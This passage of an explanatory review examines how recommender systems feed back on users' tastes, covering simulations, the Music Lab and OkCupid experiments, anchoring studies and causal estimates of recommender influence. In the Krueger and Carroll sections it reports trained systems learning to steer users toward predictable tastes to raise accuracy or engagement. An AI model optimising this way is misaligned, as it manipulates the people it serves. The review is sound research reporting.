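The second theorem also assumes that no single showing can change interest by more than a fixed amount, and that once interest is extreme, the average showing pushes it further out by at least a minimum amount. Interest is then certain to grow without limit in one direction or the other.

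In the simulation, a recommender shows a viewer five items at a time from a set of 100, and does this 5,000 times. The probability that the viewer clicks on an item rises with interest, from 50 per cent at zero to 88 per cent at 2 and 99 per cent at 5. A click moves interest by a fixed step, which differs between items, and ignoring the item moves interest one step the other way. If a click raises interest, the next click becomes more likely, which tends to raise interest further. Even if interest grows to infinity, the viewer's behaviour changes little past 5, where they already click almost every time.

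They compared five recommenders:

- Random picks any five items.
- Oracle knows the viewer's current interests exactly and shows the top five.
- Optimal Oracle knows the step sizes and shows the five items that clicks push up fastest.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, estimates click rates and adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item at random and shows the items with the highest draws.

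The viewer's interests moved fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every recommender except Random, both the recommendations and the strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

Oracle makes no mistakes about what the viewer likes, yet it changed the viewer faster than the two recommenders that had to learn from clicks. It always shows current favourites, the viewer usually clicks on them, and the clicks strengthen the preference. The other two sometimes showed other items by mistake, which slowed this process. Optimal Oracle was faster still because it shows the items that will change the viewer most, regardless of what the viewer likes now. It also gets the most clicks in the long run, so in this model an operator who maximises long-run clicks will also maximise the change in the viewer.

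Exploration also unexpectedly sped up the change in the viewer's interests when Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to Oracle's rankings. Without noise, Oracle keeps showing the items the viewer liked at the start. With some noise, it occasionally tries others, including some that move the viewer's interests in larger steps, and these then rise to the top and stay there. More noise slowed the change again because Oracle no longer showed any item consistently. So exploration can correct a recommender's mistaken estimates of its users while also finding the items that change those users most.

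### A growing pool of items

The theorems concern items that the service keeps showing forever, so one remedy is to limit how many times it shows each item. This requires a steady supply of new items. For example, a service that shows five items per screen, and each item at most ten times, needs a new item every two screens. If the catalogue stays fixed, or grows more and more slowly relative to the number of screens, the service will eventually have to show some item too many times, whatever the limit.

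New items only help if the recommender shows them. In a second experiment, with 10,000 screens, Jiang and colleagues let the pool grow at different rates. Both Oracles changed the viewer without limit at every rate, because nothing forced them to show anything but their top-ranked items. Under Thompson sampling, the change stayed limited when the pool grew in proportion to the number of screens. Under Random and UCB, it stayed limited even with slower growth, but by the argument above slower growth may only postpone the problem, and 10,000 screens may have been too few to show it. A large catalogue that doesn't grow slows the change under recommenders that explore, but speeds it up under the Oracles, which have more extreme items to choose from.

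The alarming results all depend on tastes that reinforce themselves. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider a simpler rule, in which each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k and then adds a constant b. If k is 0.1 and b is zero, an interest of 1 grows to about 117 after 50 showings. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, interest settles at 2, whatever its starting value. The calculation is the same as in the film forecast, with 1 + k in place of 0.4.

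Boredom can also stop interest from running away. In the main simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew the step sizes at random from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a joke. They state that interest in every item goes to infinity, but their second theorem doesn't cover the items that clicks make less appealing. When a user likes one of these items, they click on it, the clicks reduce the liking, and interest hovers near zero. The narrowing comes from recommenders that concentrate on the items for which a click raises interest.

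### Learning tastes while moving them

A recommender can have more control over where tastes end up than it does in Jiang's model. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) represent tastes and items as directions. An item appeals more to a person the more closely its direction matches their taste, with a score of 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete opposition. After each recommendation, the person's taste turns towards the item if the score is positive and away from it if negative.

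The paper proves that repeatedly recommending any item with a positive score will eventually turn the person's taste fully towards it. Suppose a listener's score for a song is only 0.1 and each play has an effect size of 0.1. The score rises to 0.74 after 25 plays and above 0.99 after 50. Under these assumptions, maximising ratings is "nearly trivial", because the service only needs to find one song the listener likes even slightly and keep playing it. High ratings then show only that the listener liked the song at least slightly at the start.

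For this reason, Dean and Morgenstern set a different goal of keeping tastes roughly where they began. If the catalogue is varied enough, the recommender can choose a mix of items whose effects on taste nearly cancel out. To do this, it has to know the person's initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can work that out from reactions to recommendations, even though the recommendations are already changing the person's taste. Keeping tastes fixed may not be a good goal, though, since people also change in ways they welcome.

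Many recommenders are designed as if users' tastes were fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies what happens when each recommendation instead pulls the user's taste a little towards the recommended item. In the paper's model, this pull is assumed to weaken as experience accumulates. In its example, the recommender's estimate and the user's actual taste both move, and they meet, so the recommender ends up with an accurate estimate of a taste that it helped to create.

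Where they meet depends on how strongly the recommender favours its best guess. Take two opposite items, at −1 and +1, and call the user's taste y. In the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, taste and estimate can come to rest only where:

y = tanh(a × y)

The number a measures how much the recommender favours the item with the higher estimate, and tanh is an S-shaped curve. If a is 0.5, the only solution is zero, and the user ends up with balanced tastes. If a is 2, balance is no longer stable, and even a slight preference for one item grows until it settles near +0.96 or −0.96. The film with the S-shaped curve also had two possible end points, but here the user's tastes change along with the click rate.

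More exploration keeps tastes moderate in the model of Lankireddy and colleagues, whereas a little of it made things worse in Jiang's. This is because some items in Jiang's model influence the viewer more strongly than others, and trying more items turns up the strongest. In the Lankireddy model, all items have equally strong influence, so trying more of them just mixes their effects.

### Changing users without being told to

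Dean and Morgenstern's recommender and Optimal Oracle were built to choose items for their effect on users' tastes. Whether ordinary training could produce such a system is a separate question. A recommender judged on accuracy can score better by steering its users toward tastes that are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive hidden if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited practice.

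In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. The best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary training almost never led the program to do this, because it adjusts the program to reduce its present error, and the benefit comes later.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of the program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that happen to guess high score better in later rounds and get copied. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess high, although the measure of success stayed the same. A company that tests many versions of a recommender over time and keeps the best performers is selecting in a similar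 way.

A program can learn to act as if later rounds matter even without an outer loop. In another test, a program plays repeated rounds in which defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the present round should always defect. Yet programs trained with Q-learning, a common method, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The program usually repeats its last action, so most of its records of cooperating come just after earlier cooperation, which has already raised the score. It therefore attributes the benefit of the previous action to the present one. This is a form of confounding, which also occurs when a recommender mistakes the effect of an item's prominence for people's taste.

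They also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and readers' interests shifted faster and further. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed readers' interests more than ordinary training did when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. So a weak recommender can look harmless in such a test even if a stronger one trained the same way would not be.

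Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into this environment and the experiment tests only whether the outer loop increases it. They also tried repeatedly moving each program to a different copy of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This remedy worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

In other systems the incentive is obvious, because their designers train them on long-run engagement. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes drift towards those they expect the service to satisfy. Some tastes make users' choices less random, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The table gives total engagement for three recommenders, along with scores for the same choices based on users'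 initial tastes and on the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| What the recommender was trained for | Engagement, by users' tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

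The recommender trained for the long run gained the most engagement, but judged by their original tastes, users would have been roughly indifferent to what they ended up choosing. The recommender trained for the next choice shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, so tastes still shift when the incentive to shift them is removed. The penalty kept users' tastes much closer to where they started. It also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but which left the penalised system below the short-run one.

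An operator can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. The model correctly ranked the long-run recommender below the penalised one. But it estimated the long-run recommender's score by users' initial tastes as 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. This error made the shift in tastes look smaller than it was.

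Carroll and colleagues (2022) chose a setting in which the recommender benefits from shifting users' tastes, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. It is also unclear how many services train recommenders this way. The 2022 paper refers to work by YouTube, Meta and others that brought significant gains in practice, but *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) calls such methods "largely experimental" and not yet widely used in live services.

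### More variety for each person, less for everyone

Jiang's model follows a single viewer, but a loop can also narrow what a whole population chooses, even while each person's choices broaden. Suppose ten readers each stick to a different author, and a recommender persuades them all to spend half their reading time on an eleventh. Each reader now reads two authors instead of one, but the most-read author's share of all reading has risen from 10 per cent to 50. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox.

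In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people to simulate users who always followed recommendations and users who never did. Following recommendations made individual users' purchases more evenly spread, by 11 to 35 per cent depending on the algorithm, though the lightest buyers hardly changed. But purchases across the whole population became more concentrated under most algorithms, by up to 28 per cent.

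The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular product categories and more than doubled the average overlap between users' purchases. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested, reduced the overlap by up to a third and left overall concentration about where it would have been without recommendations. But in Jiang's simulation the perfectly accurate recommender narrowed the viewer's interests faster than those that had to learn, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a loop narrows choice. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* points out that even perfectly accurate scores can produce very unequal exposure, because small differences in score decide who gets the few places at the top.

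The paradox looks weaker in the 2026 study by Barlacchi and colleagues, where individual variety fell even without recommendations. They conclude that the earlier gain appeared only because the groups were compared just at the end. Such a comparison shows how the groups differed by then, but not whether anyone's habits had become more varied.

Both studies also measure individual variety in an odd way. They apply the Gini coefficient only to the items a person has already bought, which measures how evenly purchases are spread over those items and ignores how many items there are. Someone who buys tea five times and coffee five times scores 0, the most varied score possible. Someone who buys coffee ten times and nine other things once each scores 0.43, which counts as less varied. The steady fall in variety may partly come from this measure, because a person's regular purchases outnumber the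 occasional ones by more as the record gets longer.

Repetition can also look like discovery on this measure. On the music site Last.fm, one algorithm appeared to make individual listening more varied, but each artist had about as many listeners as before. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that people were dividing their attention differently among music they already played. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, too, the extra sales of niche products came mainly from people who had bought them before.

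Neither simulation ran away. In the 2026 study, the concentration of Amazon purchases rose quickly at first, especially when users followed more recommendations, then more slowly. Barlacchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the system was approaching a limit. Some slowing was unavoidable, since the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1 and one algorithm came close.

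## Can a false recommendation make itself true?

Simulated users react to recommendations as researchers programmed them to. To find out how real people react, researchers have given some people false information and compared them with others who got true information or none. If the misled group comes closer to matching the false information, that information has at least partly made itself true.

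Such an experiment might detect a change in what people report, choose or like, but a false claim about someone's taste comes true only if what they like changes. Someone who sees a predicted rating of five stars may give a film four stars instead of three, even though it bored them just as much as it would have otherwise. They may pick the film over another and still find it dull. Or they may enjoy it more, and go on enjoying similar films after they have forgotten the prediction.

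### Music charts turned upside down

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

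In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than in the group without counts, and a song's success varied from one world to another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. But a song's appeal, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its downloads in the group without counts, still mattered. The songs that did best in that group rarely did badly in the worlds with counts, and the worst rarely did well.

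Those counts were true, but Salganik and Watts tested false ones in a study published in 2008, with 12,207 participants. They let true counts build up and then reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped its position and download count with the least popular, the second most popular with the 47th, and so on. The site then added new downloads to the false counts as usual.

Most songs kept their false standing, but the very best recovered. Popularity followed appeal less closely than it had with true counts, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall.

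*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) later reanalyzed the same data pair by pair. The inversion had created 24 pairs of songs with swapped counts, and in 20 of them it had put the less appealing song ahead. In all 20, the more appealing song's share of later downloads was higher than its share of the displayed count, so the false lead shrank. Even the best song, which started furthest behind, beat the worst song among the second half of the participants, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and by 99 to 58 in the other.

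These results conflict less than they seem to, because the displayed count includes the false head start, so a song can stay ahead while newcomers prefer its rival. The experiment also ended while the counts were still shifting, so nobody knows how many of the false standings would have lasted.

The evidence partly supports Lanier. Counts with no basis in taste changed what people downloaded, and an operator who saw only the later counts could easily have taken them for a record of what people like. The operator couldn't have detected the error from the fall in downloads without another market for comparison. But participants could hear the songs for themselves, and enough of them preferred the best ones to undo the largest errors. Salganik and Watts could also tell how wrong the chart was, because they had a group who chose without seeing any counts. That group was a small version of Lanier's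 "observatory". It was easy to set up because nobody had heard the songs before, which isn't true of the films and music on a real platform.

Music Lab shows that people's choices changed, but not that a high count made a song sound better to them. Van de Rijt suggests that participants, given 48 unknown songs, sampled a few and downloaded the ones they liked. If so, a false chart could change what people downloaded just by changing which songs they tried.

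### When a crowd corrects itself

Van de Rijt gives a simple condition for the worse of two options to keep a false lead. The next people must choose it at least as often as earlier people did. If 90 per cent of people have chosen it so far and only 77 per cent of the next group do, the lead shrinks, and the group after that sees weaker evidence in its favour.

In his example, only 15 per cent of people would choose option A if they saw no counts, but by accident 95 per cent of the first group do. The next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the count, so 55 per cent choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share is now 75 per cent. The third group responds to that figure, and 45 per cent of it choose A, which is no longer a majority. The same arithmetic applied to the film forecasts, where the loop settled as long as one extra point of forecast added less than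 one point to the click rate.

He then checked this condition against earlier experiments in which researchers had made an option look popular even though it was no better than the alternative, and sometimes worse. The table shows some of the results.

| Experiment | Apparent share of earlier choices for the promoted option | Its share of later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the lengths of lines, when everyone else gives a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
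| The same, when one other person gives the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Guessing which of two urns a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Crowdfunding projects given four early donations, against projects given one | 80% | 66% |
| Product reviews given four early positive ratings, against reviews given one | 80% | 48% |
| Wine with vinegar in it, against untainted wine | 88% | 17% |

The first row is an easy test to pass, because a share of 100 per cent could last only if everyone agreed. The urn experiment is a harder test. Each participant drew one ball privately and saw everyone else's guesses, and the researchers paid for correct answers. After several identical guesses, it makes sense to ignore one's own ball and copy the others, which can lock everyone into a mistake. But participants relied on their own ball more often than they should have, and this kept the mistakes from spreading.

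Earlier choices sometimes had a larger influence. Crowdfunding projects that got four donations from the researchers went on to attract about eight times as many donations as projects that got none. But they attracted only about twice as many as projects that got one, and they were no more likely to reach their funding goals.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the choices would settle, so van de Rijt ran a larger one with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They answered seven questions with two options each, on topics such as wallpaper, music and which film star should be president. He chose questions on which opinion was fairly close, so that influence would have the best chance of changing the result. Among people who saw no vote counts, the less popular option got between 31 and 41 per cent of the choices. He gave that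 option a false lead with about 93 per cent of the votes, using 100 to 138 invented votes against 7 to 9 for its rival.

The first 100 people to see the false counts chose the promoted option about half the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and on all seven questions the other option eventually took the lead. Over the whole run, people who saw counts chose the promoted option at most 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw none.

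That result depends on real votes being able to outnumber the false votes that the display started with. If the operator had kept the display at 93 per cent, the later participants would presumably have gone on choosing like the first 100. The operator of a recommender system can sustain a false recommendation in this way by renewing it every day.

### When popularity decides what people see

Participants in that experiment could always choose either option. In another version, with 550 people, van de Rijt made the options shown depend on their popularity. For each new participant, the program randomly picked two earlier participants, who could be real or invented, and offered only the options those two had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the program automatically recorded it as the new participant's choice.

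With a false lead of 93 per cent, only about 13 in 100 participants would have a choice at the start. Let p be the promoted option's share so far, and q the chance that someone who is offered both options picks it. Its expected share of the next choices is then:

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is larger than p if q is more than one half, and smaller if q is less. Even then, the lead shrinks slowly. If q is 0.4, a share of 93 per cent falls only to about 92 per cent in the next group, whereas with a free choice it fell to about 50 per cent. The false counts therefore stay on display longer and keep influencing the few who can choose.

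On two of the seven questions, this was enough to make the error permanent. On one of them, about environmental ideas, 31 per cent of people who saw no counts chose the worse idea, compared with 55 per cent of those in this version when they had a choice. Van de Rijt concludes that explanations of lasting bad hits should focus mainly on what stops people from trying the alternatives, and much less on any urge to imitate.

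A recommender often controls both what people see about popularity and which options they can choose from. Few hide the alternatives as completely as this experiment did, but even the order of a list may matter. Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the 2006 Music Lab data, measuring how closely downloads followed appeal in the first and second halves of each world. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. Where the songs appeared in random order, it rose from an average of 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly the figure for a similar number of downloads by people who saw no download counts. Where the site ranked songs by popularity, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the 0.75 expected without counts.

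His argument also concerns the ranking of options, and he accepts that popularity can exaggerate the differences between them. A slightly better song may end up far ahead of its rival, and for a musician who lives on sales, the size of the gap may matter as much as the ranking.

### False predictions about one person

A chart shows everyone the same figure, but some services have displayed personal recommendations as numbers, such as the rating they expect a user to give. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues tested how such numbers affected users of MovieLens, the film site whose ratings many simulations use. They asked users to re-rate films they had rated before. The new ratings were highly consistent with the old ones when the screen showed no prediction, but when it showed a "prediction" one point above or below the original rating, they tended to move in the same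 direction.

These people had seen the films before the experiment, so the false number couldn't have changed how they experienced them. It changed their reports, and perhaps their memories. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore had people watch something new. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known television comedy and asked them to rate it from one to five stars. Most participants also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, before or after the episode but always before giving their own rating. Some of those who saw it beforehand read that the recommender was in early testing and that its prediction was tentative.

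The average ratings were as follows. A further 29 people saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 stars on average.

| When and how people saw the prediction | Told 4.5 stars | Told 1.5 stars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system still being tested | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

Showing the prediction after the episode, when it could no longer affect how much anyone enjoyed watching, shifted people's ratings about as much as showing it before. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction influences people as they decide what rating to give. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number they have been given and don't move far enough from it. The false low prediction also had more effect than the false high one, and only the low one produced a statistically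 clear difference from the group that saw no prediction.

When people were warned that the system was untested, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, though, chance could also explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.25. The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), keeps the conclusion that trust in the system matters. It also reports that the effect is linear, growing in proportion to the error in the prediction.

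Nine years later, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reviewed their experiments in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). They estimated that for each star they moved a prediction, people's own ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average. They found this effect for films, television programmes, songs and jokes, and also when they shifted the predictions of a working recommender instead of inventing them.

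An effect of that size gives an operator misleading data, but it is too small to sustain a false prediction. Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars and the system predicts four. The viewer sees the prediction and gives 3.35. The operator records an error of 0.65 stars, when the real error was a full star, so the system looks more accurate than it is. If the system adopts 3.35 as its next prediction, a similar viewer gives 3.12, and the one after that 3.04. The error shrinks because each prediction shifts a viewer's rating only about a third of the way from three stars towards the predicted value.

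False predictions can also change how much people will pay. In another experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, participants could buy songs with real money at a price they named themselves, up to 99 cents. Each extra star in the displayed prediction raised what they would pay by almost 20 per cent. The effect remained when they had to listen to the song first, so ignorance of the song can't fully explain it. People can't simply have been copying a number either, because the predictions were in stars and the prices in cents.

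Copying does seem to play a part, however. The effect was larger when the prediction and the answer used the same format, and replacing numbers with graphics reduced it. None of the seven display designs the team tried removed it entirely. An average of other users' ratings had about as much influence as a personalized prediction.

When participants saw a list of top recommendations without predicted scores, the list had no discernible effect on how they rated the items afterwards. Many services now rank items without displaying a score. These rankings can still affect what people choose, but the experiments give little reason to think that being on the list makes people rate an item more highly once they've tried it.

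### A bad match labelled as a good one

In July 2014, the dating site OkCupid disclosed a test of its recommendations. The site gave each pair of users a match percentage. According to *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a post on the company's blog, the percentage was very good at predicting whether people's messages would succeed and how long their conversations would last. But users could see the percentage, so the staff wondered whether it worked "just because we tell people it does".

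OkCupid told pairs with a true match of 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent. These pairs sent more first messages than pairs who saw the true figure, and were more likely to exchange four messages, the company's threshold for a real conversation. The pattern also seemed to hold for exchanges of contact details, though the data were noisier. OkCupid then told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. The Society Pages' *Does Homogamy Matter* (2014) reports that, in the full design, pairs with true matches of 30, 60 and 90 per cent saw a figure that was wrong two-thirds of the time, as it would be if the site picked one of the three figures at random.

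Conversations were most likely when the pair was a good match and knew it, so the algorithm had picked up something real. But Rudder reports that if a pair could have only one of the two, "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". The experiment is close to the test needed to assess Lanier's argument, because it separates what the recommender detected from what it caused by announcing a result. The site's ordinary records mixed the two together. A falsely low figure can also discourage people from writing to each other, and if a well-matched pair never write, they leave no evidence that the figure was wrong.

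It is hard to say how large the effect was because Rudder's post doesn't give the number of users or any margins of error. According to an American Mathematical Society blog, when a pair had a true match of 30 per cent and knew it, there was a 14.2 per cent chance that one would write to the other, and about one first message in ten led to a conversation. According to The Society Pages, badly matched people were only "slightly more likely" to write and keep talking when they believed they were at least a 60 per cent match.

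The experiment shows that the suggestion changed people's choices. Rudder concluded that, as far as the company could measure, it made people like each other. Four messages can't establish that, because people who trust the percentage have a reason to persist with a dull conversation. One reader made this point in the comments, saying she had spent two hours on dates with people who bored her, hoping that things would improve because the site put the match above 90 per cent. It would take a later measurement to show whether people's feelings changed too.

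### What would count as changed liking

The natural test is to withdraw the false information and see whether its effect remains. OkCupid could have run this test, because it told users their correct match percentages after the experiment. It could have compared the share of falsely encouraged pairs still in touch a month later with the share of correctly informed pairs, but Rudder's post reports no such comparison.

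Ratings need the same kind of follow-up. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has examined whether the effect of a false prediction lasts, and they suggest measuring it again after delays of between a day and a month. This would also help to choose between their explanations. If people rely on the number because they trust the system to be accurate, the effect should weaken once they have forgotten the number or learned that it was false. If the number leads them to remember the parts of a film that fit it, the altered memory could remain after they have forgotten the number.

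A follow-up would still test the effect of only one false recommendation. In the models of shifting taste, each showing changes a person's taste slightly, and the changes add up over hundreds of showings. Music Lab let people take part only once, and viewers of the television comedy saw a single episode. To test the models, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different recommendations for weeks or months, then stop recommending and see what they choose.

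## How much of what people choose is the recommender's doing?

Experiments with false ratings and charts show that a recommendation can change what people choose, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, when the recommendations are the system's actual best guesses. The easiest figure to collect is the share of visits that arrive through a recommendation. On Amazon in 2013 and 2014, this share was about 30 per cent for product pages overall and more than half for shoes and clothing.

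Those figures come from *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015), which explains why they overstate the recommender's effect. Someone shopping for winter gloves clicks on a hat recommended beside them. People who need gloves often need a hat too, so this shopper might have searched for one anyway. The paper calls this a convenience click if the recommendation only made the hat easier to find. A causal click leads to a page the shopper wouldn't otherwise have visited. The log records both the same way, and convenience clicks are probably common, since collaborative filters recommend things that the same people tend to want.

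### Sudden crowds on Amazon

To separate clicks caused by recommendations from those on products people would have visited anyway, Sharma and colleagues used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar. They looked for days when traffic to one product jumped to at least five times its usual level, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. Steady direct visits suggest that the extra visitors had no prior interest in the recommended products, so the recommendations probably caused any extra clicks on them.

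Suppose 100 people a day visit the page for a pair of gloves, and 12 of them click on the recommended hat. One day 1,100 people visit and 42 click on the hat, while searches for the hat stay at their usual level. The extra 1,000 visitors produced 30 extra clicks, a rate of 3 per cent. At that rate, the recommendation causes 3 of the 12 clicks on an ordinary day.

Across about 4,300 such surges, the causal click rate was about 3 per cent, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that at most a quarter of the clicks were causal. If the same fraction holds for all of Amazon's recommendations, they caused about 8 per cent of visits to product pages instead of 30. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly chose which of its 600,000 participants got recommendations. Those who got them viewed 5 to 9 per cent more pages.

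The agreement between the two figures is less reassuring than it looks, because they measure different things. A recommendation that diverts a shopper from one hat to another causes a click, but the shopper views no more pages than before. A test that counts pages will not detect the diversion, even though diversion is how a prediction about someone's choice can fulfil itself.

The Amazon estimate also depends on the crowd being like the usual visitors. If people in the crowd were less inclined to browse, they would click on fewer hats, and the method would wrongly count the difference as convenience clicks. Sharma and colleagues checked this and found that the crowds were, if anything, more interested in the product's category. But the study covered only the "customers who bought this also bought" lists, which aren't personalised, and its records didn't reliably show purchases.

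### Films withheld at random

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on MovieLens, a site that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. In each set, they randomly made one film eligible for the "top picks" on the user's home page. They made another eligible only for a survey, which showed its title and poster and asked what rating the user expected to give it. The third was a control that appeared in neither.

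Over six months, users watched 1.2 per cent of the control films, 1.4 per cent of the survey-only films and 3.2 per cent of the films eligible for recommendation. These figures cover the sets in which at least one film appeared in the survey or the top picks. By this measure, about 60 per cent of the viewings of eligible films wouldn't have happened within the six months without recommendation.

That is far more than a quarter, and the kind of choice may explain much of the difference. A shopper looking at gloves knows what they need and can search for it, while a MovieLens user has hundreds of promising unseen films and little reason to think of any particular one. Without a prompt, the user would watch few of them.

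The design may also exaggerate the effect. Each person chooses among films from all three groups, so if someone spends an evening on a recommended film instead of a control film, one rate rises and the other falls. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations redirect viewing, but it doesn't show that they make people watch more films.

It also measured what users thought of a film before they chose it. On average, recommending a film didn't move the rating users expected to give it closer to the site's prediction. Among the most uncertain users, it moved that rating about a twentieth of a star closer. These results probably understate the effect, because films were dropped from the comparison once users had watched them, which excluded the most persuasive recommendations. Recommendations also made people much more likely to open a film's details page, which suggests that recommendations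 work partly by getting people to investigate. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect more of these expectations, which ordinary rating data leave out.

### Bots that copy real viewers

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts, or bots, and the viewing records of 125 people, most of whom watched some far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's record, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the record. The other three only followed recommendations: one always took the first video in the sidebar, one picked from the sidebar at random and one picked from the home page at random.

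The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

The results are good evidence against the idea that following every recommendation leads people to extremes, at least on the YouTube of early 2023. Earlier claims of radicalisation mostly concern the site before it changed its algorithm in 2019, and nobody can now rerun that version. But the comparison doesn't include a YouTube without recommendations. The real people were shown recommendations while they chose, and some of the videos they watched may have been recommended. So the gap that Hosseinmardi and colleagues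 call "preference" doesn't measure unprompted choice or show how the preference arose.

In a second test, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate ones, however long the earlier history was. A few remained on the home page even after 90, and they declined more slowly for bots with a longer history.

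*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a similar test on TikTok. Cooking videos made up 16 per cent of the feed of an account that had stopped showing interest in them, compared with 30.5 per cent for an account that kept watching them. When an account explicitly signalled that it wasn't interested, cooking videos became about as rare as in a feed with no personalisation. On these systems, people who start behaving differently aren't locked into an old profile. But the test accounts were bots programmed to change their behaviour, and a person whose tastes have changed may not want to change theirs.

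### Working backwards from one table of ratings

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to estimate a recommender's influence without an experiment or a history of what people saw. They start with a single table of users' ratings and try to recover the ratings people would have given without the recommender. They say this is impossible without strong assumptions, and they make five:

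1. The recommender predicts ratings from similarities between items, and the recommendations that users accept enter the table as new ratings.
2. Nobody knows which recommendations each user accepted, so a probability of acceptance can stand in for the missing record.
3. The recommender leaves each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
4. The effect of each further round of feedback shrinks according to powers of one constant, α.
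5. The feedback is weak enough that all the rounds together add up to a finite amount.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the table into separate patterns, each with a strength. One pattern might be that people who like one war film tend to like others. Under the five assumptions, feedback changes a pattern's true strength s as follows:

observed strength = s / (1 − αs²)

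Feedback exaggerates strong patterns much more than weak ones. If α is 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.3 appears as 0.33, while one with a true strength of 0.8 appears as 2.22. The method inverts the formula to get a corrected table, then looks for ratings that don't fit the usual relation between the observed table and the corrected one.

Sinha and colleagues score each collection of ratings by the share that a recommender seems to have influenced. Two collections of joke ratings, gathered without a recommender, scored 4 and 5 per cent. Netflix scored 27 per cent, and three MovieLens collections scored between 28 and 38 per cent, with the largest of the three scoring highest.

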